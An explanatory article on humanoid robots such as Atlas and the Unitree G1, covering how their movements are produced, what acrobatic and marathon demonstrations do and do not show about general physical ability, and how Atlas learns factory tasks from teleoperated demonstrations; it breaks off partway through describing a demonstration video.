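# Humanoid robots and general-purpose physical intelligence: what Atlas, Optimus and their rivals can do, and what their agility shows

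## What a humanoid robot is and how its movements are produced

A humanoid robot is a machine with roughly the layout of a human body: a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms ending in hands or grippers, and usually two legs. University laboratories have built such machines since the 1970s. Companies now build them for sale, on the theory that factories, warehouses and homes already suit the human body, so a machine with the same shape could work in them without anyone rebuilding them. The best known include Atlas, from the American firm Boston Dynamics (which the South Korean carmaker Hyundai controls), Tesla's Optimus, Agility Robotics' Digit, and the robots of Figure AI in the United States and of Unitree and UBTECH in China.

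Online videos of humanoid robots mostly show them dancing, kickboxing and doing parkour. In their paid work, Digit carries containers in warehouses and Figure's robots work on assembly lines, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. The article also includes two forecasts from 2025. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the remaining problem was a few years from being solved, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but some probably arises because people watch the same footage and make different assumptions about what produced the movement.

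### The parts of a current humanoid

Boston Dynamics (2026) unveiled the production version of Atlas in January 2026. It stands 1.9 metres tall, weighs 90 kilograms and has 56 degrees of freedom. A degree of freedom is one independent way a robot can move, usually one joint axis. An elbow that only bends has one, and a shoulder that lifts, swings and twists has three.

Electric motors drive the joints. In a 2026 webinar, Boston Dynamics engineers explained that their older robots used different motors in different places, while the new Atlas uses two types almost everywhere. They say these deliver two to five times the performance of anything on the market. Reusing the same two types makes the left and right legs the same part. It also makes the robot look less human, as do joints that rotate all the way round.

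According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), Atlas can lift 50 kilograms for an instant, 30 kilograms repeatedly and 20 kilograms with one hand. A battery charge lasts about four hours, or two hours with heavy lifting. The robot carries two batteries and changes them itself in about three minutes. It stays on because one battery remains in place while it changes the other.

Hands are harder to build than legs. An earlier Atlas gripper had seven degrees of freedom, touch sensors and cameras in the palm, and could detect that it had dropped something, according to Boston Dynamics' *Ask a Roboticist*. The company showed a newer hand in October 2026. It is about the size of a human hand, has 13 degrees of freedom, and can drill wood and tighten a nut with its fingertips, as 김 (2026) reported for a South Korean business newspaper in *드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화*. It can also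 use grinders, according to Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026). Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at the company, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in a passage from the magazine IEEE Spectrum that Lee (2026) reproduces in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. The magazine itself argues that fitting every human ability into a human-sized hand makes it fragile or expensive, and probably both.

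Cameras around the head give Atlas a 360-degree view, except for small gaps where the carrying handles on its back block it. The fingers and palms sense touch. The robot also senses its own joint positions, speeds and forces. This is called proprioception, and it is how people know where their feet are with their eyes shut. A computer in the head processes all this data. It has to match a powerful desktop machine, be waterproof, and survive a two-metre fall onto the edge of a table. On the electric Atlas, Boston Dynamics uses an Nvidia computer to run AI models alongside what it calls whole-body and manipulation controllers. Roughly, a model outputs where the hands and feet should go, and the controllers calculate the motor forces that get them there without tipping the robot over.

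### Five ways to pick up a box

When a robot bends down, takes a box in both hands and lifts it, its motors need a new command many times a second. Those commands could come from five quite different sources.

An engineer could have written the whole movement in advance, as a timetable of target angles for every joint. Roboticists call this scripted behaviour, and the robot departs from the script only to make small corrections for balance, if it makes any. The corrections may come from model predictive control, which repeatedly computes the best short sequence of movements from a physics model and carries out its first part. In *The Universal Robot*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) expected the first general-purpose robots to run on programs of the type "Do step A, then B, then C". He warned that if such a robot banged its elbow while chopping beef in a customer's kitchen,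 the customer would have to find it somewhere else to chop or ask the software company for a fix.

A person could also be doing the lifting from a distance. In teleoperation, a remote human controls the robot, either to do a task or to record training examples. The operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset, and the robot's hands follow the operator's hands while its own controllers keep it balanced. Boston Dynamics lists teleoperation as one of three ways to run Atlas, along with autonomous operation and steering by tablet. Employees also do much of the training this way, guiding Atlas with headsets and motion-capture suits instead of programming it manually, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*.

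The other three methods all use a policy, a program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The policy is usually a neural network, and the methods differ in what engineers train it to do.

Motion tracking begins with a recording, often of a person in a motion-capture suit. Software fits the recorded movement to the robot's proportions. Engineers then use reinforcement learning to train a policy by trial and error, with a numerical reward for following the recorded movement without falling. For robots, this training happens mostly in simulation, where falls do no damage. Atlas's running and somersaults come from this method. The resulting policy reacts to its sensors, so it can absorb a shove that would topple a purely scripted robot. But a plain motion-tracking policy still follows the recording. If the recorded movement is lifting a box and the box has since moved, the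 robot will keep its balance but make the lifting motion where the box used to be.

Simulation has problems of its own because simulators get friction, soft materials and odd lighting slightly wrong. Roboticists call this difference from the real world the reality gap. Moravec's 1991 forecast that robots of the 2020s would rehearse their tasks in simulation was a good guess, though he pictured the robot doing it in the customer's kitchen just before cooking. Most of the rehearsal now takes place on the developer's computers before the robot arrives.

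Engineers can also train a policy on box-lifting itself. They may use reinforcement learning, which rewards the policy for getting the box off the table, or imitation learning, which trains it to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The policy usually receives camera images, so it can direct the robot's hands to the box. It may still fail in situations too different from its training. For example, a policy trained on brown boxes on a waist-high table may handle a brown box at the far end of that table but fail on a white one on the floor.

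Finally, the lift could come from a policy trained on many tasks, including box-lifting. Toyota Research Institute and Boston Dynamics call theirs a large behavior model, which is trained on demonstrations and steered by language. A model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements is more commonly called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Some developers add an embodied reasoning model, a vision-language model that plans and monitors a task while another model produces the movements. Scott Kuindersma, who leads robotics research at Boston Dynamics, told The Robot Report that training a single network on many long tasks "will lead to better generalization". This is the approach's main assumption, and it needs to be tested on each robot.

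Here is what each method uses to choose the next movement, and what would typically happen if somebody interfered with the box.

| Method | What the next movement depends on | The box moves 20 cm | A soft bag replaces the box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Script | The clock, plus balance corrections | Hands close on the old spot | Hands close as if on a box |
| Teleoperation | The operator's view and judgement | Operator adjusts | Operator adjusts |
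| Motion tracking | The recording, plus proprioception | Hands close on the old spot | Hands close as if on a box |
| Policy for one task | Cameras and other sensors | Adjusts, if training covered such positions | Probably fails |
| Policy for many tasks | Cameras, other sensors and an instruction | Adjusts, if training covered such positions | May succeed |

The categories in the table overlap. Developers often fine-tune a many-task policy, which means training the general model further on examples of one task or one robot, and the result falls somewhere between the bottom two rows. They also mix methods within a single behaviour, so a robot could walk to the box using one method and grasp it using another. When Boston Dynamics put wheels on Atlas in November 2026, it combined classical model-based motor control with reinforcement learning for the whole body, according to Slashdot's *Boston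 Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026).

### Why a short video cannot tell them apart

All five methods can produce the same ten-second video of the lift when the box is where everyone expected it. They differ in what would have happened if the box had been somewhere else, which the video doesn't show.

A disturbance on camera gives some evidence of how a robot is controlled. In a video of an earlier electric Atlas handling covers in a mock factory task, the robot reacted when a fixture moved and when a cover failed to go in. A fixed script could not have produced those reactions, but a person controlling the robot through a headset could have, and nothing in the footage rules that out. The evidence against it is a statement from Boston Dynamics, relayed by The Robot Report, that the video contained no "prescribed or teleoperated movements". There is no particular reason to doubt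 the statement, but many robot videos come without one.

Videos also tend to show only the successful takes. Suppose a robot manages the lift one time in ten. A crew that films 22 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one good take (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90), and can post only that one. One of the Boston Dynamics engineers remarked that most companies show lots of videos of robots that never fall, while in the lab robots "fall all the time".

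The setting can also make a robot look more capable than it is. A robot can perform a dance routine on a flat floor without using its cameras, because the floor is the same everywhere and it doesn't have to handle any objects. Scientific American contrasts this with crossing a messy bedroom in the dark while carrying a bowl of soup, where every step requires a new correction. Viewers can learn about a robot's motors and balance control from a flawless dance, but not whether it could find the bowl of soup.

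### What would count as general ability

General-purpose physical intelligence is a robot's ability to do many physical tasks, including ones it has not practised, in unfamiliar places, reliably and without human help. This ability is too broad to measure all at once, but an evaluator can divide it into four things to count.

- **Breadth** is the number of different tasks that one robot can do with one set of software. Moravec's universal robot would have cleaned bathrooms, weeded lawns and tuned car engines, but with separately written software for each job, like a personal computer. That is breadth of a sort. It gives no help with a job for which nobody has written the program.
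- **Transfer** is how well the robot does with objects, rooms and instructions that were absent from its training. The useful figure is the drop from its score in familiar conditions.
- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed, and small shortfalls add up fast. A chore with ten steps, each of which works 95 percent of the time, comes out right about 60 percent of the time. A robot that lifts a box every minute with 99 percent success will still fumble about five times in an eight-hour shift.
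- **Independence** from people is best measured by counting human interventions. A human intervention is any moment in a trial or shift when a person corrects, resets or takes over the robot. Resets are easy to overlook. If somebody puts the box back on the table after each failed grasp, that person is doing part of the job.

Existing machines do very well on some of these measures and badly on others. A welding arm in a car plant is extremely reliable and needs almost no help, but it does only one thing. A teleoperated humanoid may have wide breadth and good transfer, but both come from the operator, and the robot has no independence. A high score on one measure is therefore hard to interpret without the other three for the same robot under the same conditions. Companies tend to publish little of this information. Boston Dynamics advertises "physical intelligence out of the box" and customisation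 for a new application in less than a day, and its product sheet lists precise figures for weight, reach and charging time but no success rate for any task.

"Understanding" is harder to define. A workable definition for robots is tracking what matters in a physical situation well enough to act correctly when the situation changes in ways the robot wasn't trained for. This definition was chosen because it can be tested. Some philosophers reject it because they hold that no amount of well-adapted behaviour amounts to understanding, a view that has long been disputed.

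A thought experiment in Moravec's *Robots That Rove* (1984) shows how the definition works. A wheeled robot has orders to go down a hall, enter the third door and fetch a cup. Its door-recognising program misses the second door because of posters and poor light, so the robot miscounts and heads through the fourth door, which leads to a stairwell. A separate program that detects drops then takes over and backs the robot away. Moravec wrote that an onlooker might say the robot was determined to go through the door until it noticed the stairs and took fright. He defended this description, writing that the robot came by such emotions "as honestly as any living animal".

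By the definition above, the robot tracks drops, and would presumably do so at a staircase it had never encountered. It does not track which door it has reached, because a poster can make it miscount. A robot can therefore understand one feature of its surroundings and miss another a metre away, which a single verdict on the whole machine would hide. The definition leaves open what the robot feels, if anything.

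### Moravec's paradox

People tend to judge robots as they judge each other, which goes wrong because what is easy for people can be hard for machines, and the reverse. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old child at seeing and moving about was hard for them and perhaps impossible. Other researchers of the period made similar observations.

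The Stanford Cart, a camera-carrying robot that retired in 1980, moved one metre at a time and needed about 15 minutes of computing before each move, so crossing a large room took some five hours. Moravec recalled that around the early 1970s, reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. By 1991 his university had built computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but robotics could have supplied only a complex and unreliable machine for moving the pieces. His explanation was evolutionary. He argued that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are well organised for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and people seemed good at it only because they had never had any competition.

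In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says nobody has tested it, and that the examples that seem to support it are a biased sample. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these tasks uninteresting and leave them out, so the remaining tasks make it look as if what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. He adds that object recognition was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until a deep learning breakthrough around 2012. He warns that robotics could see a similar breakthrough, and that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone counting on slow progress there.

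This criticism of the paradox as a forecasting rule seems right. Moravec's own sentence lists mobility as hard for machines, and legged robots now run and somersault, so the rule did not identify which skills would take machines longest to acquire. The weaker claim that difficulty for a person is a poor guide to difficulty for a machine still holds, and it is the one that matters for watching robots. Among people, agility is decent evidence of wider physical competence. Anyone who can land a somersault can almost certainly also find a particular shirt in a full gym bag by feel, because gymnasts spend years handling objects before they learn to tumble. A robot that can somersault may have practised nothing else.

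## Atlas running, dancing and somersaulting

Boston Dynamics has built two robots called Atlas and made them agile by different methods. The older, hydraulic Atlas, which appeared in the company's parkour and dance videos until about 2023, used pumped oil to move its joints. Its successor uses electric motors and learned to cartwheel and breakdance in simulation. The two can look much alike on video, but people played a different part in producing each robot's movements.

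### Parkour on the hydraulic Atlas

Engineers worked out each parkour move well before filming. They described the move, such as a jump off a platform, and an optimisation program searched for joint movements and forces that would achieve it within the robot's physical limits. The results went into a library of templates, according to Boston Dynamics' *Flipping the Script with Atlas*. This left the robot less to compute while moving.

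On the course, Atlas scanned its surroundings 15 times a second with a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours. Software picked out the flat faces of boxes and ramps. The engineers also supplied an approximate map listing the stunt to perform at each obstacle, so Atlas only needed the camera to find each obstacle's exact position. It could still find and jump onto a box that somebody had moved half a metre to the side, but if the box was moved too far, the robot failed to find it and stopped.

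Model predictive control turned the template into movement. For the parkour and dance videos, the controller used a very simple physics model that covered only the robot's centre of mass and its overall resistance to rotation, as Boston Dynamics' *Picking Up Momentum* explains. Even so, the controller could adapt a jump off a 40-centimetre platform to a 52-centimetre one, though going from a fast forward jog into a backflip was too large a change to make on the fly.

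For a 2023 video, the engineers expanded the model to include every joint and the momentum of every limb. The controller could then speed up a flip by tucking in the arms and legs, as figure skaters do, and slow it for landing by spreading them. A colleague had designed the flip as an animation. Boston Dynamics reported that the robot kept getting tangled in its own limbs in trial runs, and the engineers had to improve the control system to avoid these collisions.

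The hydraulic Atlas therefore corrected its movements as it went, but people chose which movements it made. Benjamin Stephens, who led its controls team, said in a video quoted by Futurism that it was "not the robot just magically deciding to do parkour". When Atlas danced, it did not perceive its surroundings at all, although the controller still constantly adjusted its balance.

Boston Dynamics has been fairly open about failed takes. The description of its video *Atlas* (2019) gives a success rate of about 80 percent for the gymnastic routine shown. Two years later, the robots ran a parkour course that took almost 90 seconds. The company's *Leaps, Bounds, and Backflips* reports that Atlas got a vault over a balance beam right about half the time during filming. On the other runs, it cleared the beam but lost its balance and fell backwards.

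On one nearly perfect take, both robots landed their backflips, but one then stumbled slightly while pumping its arm in celebration. The team had never run that gesture after a backflip. A person who can land a backflip can pump an arm afterward without practicing the two together. The stumble suggests that the robot's skill didn't extend far beyond the sequences its engineers had tested.

### One somersault, from recording to robot

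Model predictive control was also limited because engineers had to specify in advance which parts of the body would touch the ground and when. The standard controller allowed contact only through the hands and feet, so the robot could not do a forward roll, which puts its weight on its forearms and back. Motion tracking does not require engineers to specify these contacts. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute, an American robotics laboratory, used motion tracking on the electric Atlas. The hardest movement was a cartwheel leading into a backflip.

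The motion-capture recording of a person doing it lasts 5.9 seconds. Software fits it to Atlas by finding joint angles that keep the robot's head, hands, feet and other landmarks close to the person's, without pushing any of them through the floor or each other. Sometimes the timing has to change too, because objects of every size fall at the same rate. A small robot that jumps two-thirds as high as a tall person spends about 18 percent less time in the air, so it can't copy the person's timing.

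The motion-tracking policy is trained in a simulator, where 4,096 copies of the robot practise at once. Fifty times a second, it receives the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity, how fast the torso is turning, its own previous command, and the next frame of the recording. It gets no camera image and no measurement of the robot's position in the room, height or forward speed. It outputs corrections to the recorded joint angles. Without these corrections, the robot would just play back the recording and would probably fall over.

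The reward measures how close the simulated robot is to the recording at each moment:

r = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−‖eᵢ‖² / 4σᵢ²)

Each eᵢ is one kind of error, wᵢ is its weight, and σᵢ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Sleiman and colleagues use seven kinds, all with a weight of 1: the position, orientation, speed and turning rate of the trunk, the joint angles, and the positions and orientations of key body parts. For the orientation of the trunk, σ is 0.5 radians, so the term simplifies to exp(−e²). Its value is 0.99 out of 1 for an error of 6 degrees, 0.37 for 57 degrees, and about 0.02 for 115 degrees. The policy also loses reward for jerky commands and for straining the robot's joints, and gains a little for every step it survives.

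Other developers use much the same formula. *HuMiT* (2026), a system for teleoperating humanoids, also adds up weighted exponentials of tracking errors. Sleiman and colleagues' version has no terms specific to somersaults, such as a separate reward for landing one, so it can also train a crawl or a dance if developers swap the recording.

The backflip is hard because the robot can't change its angular momentum, which is its total amount of spin, once it leaves the ground. If its centre of mass rises half a metre, it has about 0.64 seconds in the air and must average roughly one and a half revolutions a second. The policy can issue about 32 commands in that time. These can speed up or slow the turn by tucking or opening the body, but they can't make up for a push-off that was much too weak. The policy learns to push off properly because a bad push-off lowers its reward throughout the rest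 of the flip.

Early in training, the simulated robot would nearly always crash before it reached the landing, so it would rarely practise it. Engineers avoid this by starting many attempts partway through the recording, some with the robot already upside down. They start more attempts in the sections that are going badly. An imaginary force also holds the body up at first, which Sleiman and colleagues compare to a gymnastics coach's support. The force fades to zero as the policy improves.

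The engineers also vary the simulated world so that the policy doesn't depend on details the simulator gets wrong. Sleiman and colleagues varied the friction of the floor, changed the mass of each body part by up to 10 percent, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robot at random moments. They left out delays between a command and the motor's response. In later simulated tests, delay reduced success more than any other disturbance, though the policy still worked with short delays.

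Training one such policy took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. RAI Institute's *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production* (2025) reports about 150 million runs of the simulator for each Atlas manoeuvre. The engineers then copied the finished policy onto the robot without further training.

In the published experiments, Atlas did the cartwheel into a backflip only in simulation. The real robot performed a forward roll, a cartwheel and a short breakdance, among other movements. During the roll, the tilt of its trunk differed from the recording by 8 degrees on average and 30 degrees at most, so the policy could deviate considerably to stay in control. A February 2026 video showed the real robot doing a cartwheel and backflip (Sebayang, 2026, *Boston Dynamics’ new Atlas humanoid robot pulls off backflip with cartwheel*). According to Boston Dynamics' *Atlas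 Airborne*, the research version of Atlas was getting "one last run in the sun", with help from the RAI Institute.

Atlas's running also comes from policies trained with references from human motion capture and animation, as shown in Boston Dynamics' *Walk, Run, Crawl, RL Fun*, a video from the same partnership. When the electric Atlas walks or jogs, it rolls from heel to toe and nearly straightens its knees. Sleiman and colleagues say such features are extremely hard to get by designing rewards alone, and they partly credit the human recordings. A natural stride is therefore weak evidence that a robot resembles a person in any other way.

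### From the simulator to real motors

Even a small omission from the simulator can widen the reality gap. The ankles and waist of the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, contain linkages that are slow to simulate accurately. Sleiman and colleagues trained policies for three movements, once with a model that approximated the linkages and once with a model that ignored them. The two sets of policies did about equally well in simulation, but those trained without the linkages failed consistently on the real G1.

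Motors cause similar trouble because a real motor has less torque available the faster it turns, and a hard landing can force it to absorb so much energy that the robot's electrical protection cuts in. In *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built both effects into their training for the G1, along with delays of up to 15 milliseconds. Before they added the torque limits, flips on the real robot were unreliable. Acrobatic movements with heavy landings became stable only after they also penalised excessive braking in the knees.

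Their hardware results are among the most useful on robot acrobatics because they include the number of attempts. A single policy performed 24 difficult movements on the G1 and succeeded in 143 of 157 trials (91 percent). A trial counted as a success only if nobody intervened and no safety system stopped the robot. Flips succeeded in 53 of 55 attempts, while the category called acrobatics had the lowest success rate, at 12 of 15.

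These figures are better than those Boston Dynamics reported for the hydraulic Atlas, but they don't transfer to the electric Atlas. The G1 weighs about 35 kilograms and the research version of Atlas about 100. Sleiman and colleagues report "consistent success" for their policies on hardware but don't give trial counts for Atlas's acrobatics. They also trained a separate policy for each movement on hardware, whereas Wang and colleagues used one for all 24.

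### Robots that see the ground

In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compare motion tracking to memorising a routine. Their G1 robot does not follow a recording after training. Its policy uses depth images to place the feet, while a person sets the speed and direction by remote control.

The robot climbed and descended stairs in all ten attempts at each, and crossed a deep gap in eight of ten. In another test it walked for four minutes over several staircases without falling or needing physical help. The hardware tests used separate policies for stairs, platforms and running, and the robot had to stop before switching between them.

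Much of the success came from teaching the robot to avoid the edges of steps. Reinforcement learning tends to find the movements that take the least effort, which often means stepping on the nearest edge. A version trained without a penalty for stepping on edges crossed the gap 99.94 percent of the time in simulation, but on the real robot it managed three crossings out of ten because the robot's feet slipped.

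In *Echo in the Steps*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used harder footing, with stepping stones 20 centimetres across and narrow beams. A robot needs some memory to cross these, because its camera may lose sight of a foothold before the foot lands. Their policy keeps features from earlier depth images and gives more weight to images with sharp changes in depth near the robot. It completed an average of 92.7 percent of simulated crossings, compared with 76 percent for Zhu and colleagues' method, and it also worked on a real G1.

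In *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the G1 robot to cross terrain by stepping, climbing or vaulting. They used software to join recordings of people so that a run could lead into a vault or climb from many different distances. They trained a separate policy for each skill, then used the behaviour of all of them to train a single policy that took camera input. A person still set the speed and direction, but the robot chose the manoeuvre based on its camera view.

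The resulting robot climbed a 1.25-metre wall, nearly its own height, in 3.63 seconds. Although it had trained on one obstacle at a time, it crossed courses with several. When people moved obstacles by about half a metre during a run, it adjusted its approach and kept going. The hydraulic Atlas could also handle a box half a metre out of place, but its engineers had chosen which stunt it would perform there.

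Wu and colleagues ran 500 simulated trials per task. The policy cleared obstacles between 36 and 94 centimetres high in 90 to 100 percent of trials. A comparison policy trained without human recordings cleared the lowest obstacle every time but never cleared the 58-centimetre one. It had not learned to use its arms. So although this robot chooses among manoeuvres, it still learned them from recordings of people.

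A robot with a camera may choose even less for itself. The G1 in *Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) has one, but an operator walks it up to each obstacle and then triggers a particular recorded movement.

The hardware results so far are easiest to compare by what people had already decided before the robot moved.

| Robot and task | Camera | What people chose | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
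| Hydraulic Atlas, gymnastic routine (Boston Dynamics) | No | The whole routine | About 80% |
| Hydraulic Atlas, vault during filming (Boston Dynamics) | Yes | The stunts and a rough map | About half |
| G1, 24 acrobatic movements (Wang and colleagues) | No | The exact movement | 143 of 157 |
| G1, stairs up, stairs down and gap (Zhu and colleagues) | Yes | Speed and direction | 10, 10 and 8 of 10 |

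### The Beijing half-marathons

Laboratory trials last seconds or minutes, usually on a course the researchers built. Beijing has held two much longer public tests. Twenty-one humanoid robots started a half-marathon there in April 2025, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, fell once and had its battery changed three times. It followed a human runner who wore a signalling device, and operators with remote controls accompanied most of the other robots. One robot fell at the start and another ran into a barrier.

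In April 2026 an autonomous robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor won the second race in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record of about 57. Another Honor robot finished about two minutes sooner, but it was steered by remote control, which the rules penalised. The organisers said about 40 percent of the entrants ran autonomously. Some robots fell or hit barriers.

Cutting the winning time by more than two-thirds in a year is remarkable progress. A half-marathon tests things a somersault doesn't, such as whether the motors overheat and whether the gait stays stable over tens of thousands of steps. But it barely tests how well a robot handles its surroundings. The robot only has to stay on a closed road and avoid collisions, and in 2025 people did most of that for the robots.

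### What the agility is evidence of

Agile robots are good at controlling their own bodies, including in conditions they haven't met before. *PredActor* (2026) reports trials in which a real robot was pushed while standing and while walking. The robot fell once in each series and recovered from the other pushes. Sleiman and colleagues attached a 2-kilogram weight to a G1's torso, and the robot could still climb onto a box and back down.

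Some of this ability extends to new movements and bodies. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' policy succeeded 98.5 percent of the time on the recordings it had trained on and 89.5 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones. *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) describes a G1 that copies a person in a motion-capture suit live, including energetic movements it hadn't trained on. *MimicAll* (2026) used a single policy for simulated robots from 16 humanoid families. The policy tracked movements for thirty seconds in 93.5 percent of trials on body variants it hadn't trained on.

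These policies do more than play back motions. They have a limited understanding of balance, momentum and contact under the working definition, which requires them to act correctly under changes they were not trained on.

They have much less information about objects. Sleiman and colleagues' G1 climbed onto a 75-centimetre box without a camera in five out of five attempts. It succeeded whenever it started within 10 centimetres of the expected distance and about 17 degrees of the expected heading, but sometimes failed outside that range. It also climbed a 55-centimetre box, well below the heights in its training. But the policy could not detect the box before the robot touched it, so the robot would presumably have started climbing even if somebody had taken the box away.

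Adding a depth camera fixes that problem but leaves others. A depth image contains shapes and distances, so a concrete block and an empty cardboard box of the same size look nearly identical in it, though only the block will support a vaulting robot. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system lacks "semantic scene understanding", meaning it doesn't recognise what things are.

Motion-tracking policies also cope poorly when a movement fails. They are rewarded for staying close to the recording, which may be the worst thing to do once a flip has gone badly wrong. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) says that such a policy "offers no way out", and trains two more: one that abandons the flip and lands the robot on its feet, and one that falls while protecting the head and hands. Other networks predict from moment to moment whether continuing or aborting is still likely to work. These predictions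 give the robot some foresight, but only about its own body and over a short period.

People supplied the goal in each of these demonstrations, as a full recording, a list of stunts or a direction on a remote control. Scott Kuindersma, who led the Atlas team, said when the parkour video came out that there were "many important problems that parkour doesn't force you to address". Boston Dynamics made a similar point in 2023, when Atlas fetched a bag of tools for a person on a scaffold. The company acknowledged that most people would find a backflip more impressive, but said that handling objects takes "a more nuanced understanding" of the robot's surroundings. Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute (2025) showed the electric Atlas using a large behavior model to perform a long sequence of object-handling tasks.

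## Atlas learning factory work from human demonstrations

In the August 2025 demonstration, Atlas put away parts of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. It walked, crouched and used both hands, while researchers interfered by closing the lid of a box and sliding the box across the floor. A neural network chose where Atlas put its hands and feet, based on camera images and a short instruction in words, whereas in the acrobatics the robot followed a recording.

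Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute built the network in four steps. Operators recorded demonstrations by teleoperation, staff checked and labelled the recordings, engineers trained one network on all the tasks together, and the team tested it on a set of tasks. The test results guided what the operators recorded next.

### Recording the demonstrations

The operator's virtual-reality headset shows a three-dimensional view from the cameras in Atlas's head. In the first version, the operator also held two controllers and wore a tracker on the chest. When the operator moved a hand one centimetre, the robot's hand moved one centimetre. Atlas could crouch to the floor or reach a high shelf, but it couldn't take a step. The team then added trackers to the operator's feet, so that Atlas steps when the operator steps. Foot placement matters even for tasks done with the hands. To take parts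 out of a tote on the floor, the robot has to stand with its feet wide apart and its knees bent, or it will bump into the tote.

The operator's movements pass through a model predictive controller before reaching the motors. Boston Dynamics had developed this controller for parkour and dance, and it keeps the robot balanced and stops its limbs from colliding. The trained network later sends its commands through the same interface. Toyota Research Institute says the network has "direct control of the entire robot" and treats hands and feet almost identically, whereas earlier humanoids usually had separate programs for walking and for the arms. The institute's description is fair as an account of how the robot chooses its movements, but the network didn't have to learn to balance from scratch, because the controller could already do that.

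Operators also receive signals from the robot's touch sensors, while the network receives only head-camera images, proprioception and the instruction. If an operator tightens a grip after feeling a part slip, the network has to learn that reaction from how the slip looks or affects the joints.

Imitation learning copies bad habits along with good ones, so the team reviewed and filtered the recordings and gave the operators feedback. In Toyota Research Institute's own study, for example, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2025), some recordings began with the robot standing still because the operator wasn't ready or the software was slow to load. Policies trained on these recordings had trouble getting started in simulation. Cutting out the still frames helped single-task policies but made the multi-task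 policy worse, and it more often started a task nobody had asked for.

Boston Dynamics trained the Atlas network on recordings from the full research robot, which has 50 degrees of freedom, and from a copy of its upper body on a stand. The copy uses the full robot's movement format without the legs, so the network can learn to grasp from either machine. Boston Dynamics also used simulated demonstrations and Toyota Research Institute's data from other robots.

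### How the network produces a movement

The network is a diffusion transformer with 450 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. This one produces its output by diffusion, starting from random numbers and refining them in steps into a plausible movement.

The method starts from random numbers when it generates an arm movement because people do the same task in different ways. Suppose a post stands in front of the robot, and half the operators reached 10 centimetres to the left of it and half 10 centimetres to the right. A network trained to output one best guess by minimising squared error would learn the average of the two and move the robot's hand into the post.

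Flow matching, the training method Boston Dynamics used, avoids this. Take a demonstrated movement A and some random noise ε of the same size, and pick a number t between 0 and 1. Blend the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·ε + t·A

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network v receives the blend, the value of t, and the observations o, which here are the images, the proprioception and the instruction. Its job is to output the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε. In its usual form, the loss that training tries to reduce is

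L = E ‖v(xₜ, t, o) − (A − ε)‖²

where E means the average over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of t.

In the post example, suppose an operator reached to +10 and the noise is −2. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the blend is 4. The network receives that 4 along with the camera images and should output 12, the distance from −2 to +10. When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to blend in, so it draws fresh noise and moves it in small steps in the direction the network gives. After training, positive noise ends up near +10 and negative noise near −10, so the hand goes round one side of the post or the other.

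The formula compares the network's output with what an operator did in a similar situation, and it has no term for whether the part ended up on the shelf. Training can therefore make a network very good at imitating operators without measuring whether it achieves what they were trying to do. The network may still learn something about the goal, since operators who want a part on a shelf act differently when it is on the floor, but only if the recordings include such situations.

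Each output is an action chunk, a short sequence of movements planned together. The Atlas network predicts 48 actions at 30 per second, or 1.6 seconds of movement. Each action specifies the joints of both grippers, the turn of the neck, and the positions and orientations of the torso, hands and feet. The robot usually carries out the first 24 actions, which take 0.8 seconds, and then the network predicts a new chunk from new images. Planning in chunks helps the robot stick with a choice. If it decided thirty times a second which side of the post to take, it might keep switching sides instead of going around.

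The drawback is that a new event can take up to 0.8 seconds to affect the plan. A part dropped from one metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds, so this network could learn to pick up a dropped part but would rarely be able to catch one. The delay doesn't necessarily make the robot fall over, because the balance controller doesn't have to wait for the next chunk.

Each predicted action also has a time attached, so the robot can carry out a chunk of actions faster than the operators moved. Boston Dynamics found it could run policies at 1.5 to 2 times the original speed without much effect on performance, though it gives no performance figures. Some tasks can't be sped up this way, because objects still fall at the same rate when the robot moves faster.

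### The Spot Workshop video

Boston Dynamics calls its main demonstration "Spot Workshop". It is a single uncut video in which one policy does three jobs:

1. Atlas takes Spot's legs from a cart, folds them and places them on a shelf.
2. It takes face plates from the cart, pulls out a bin on the bottom shelf and puts the plates in it.
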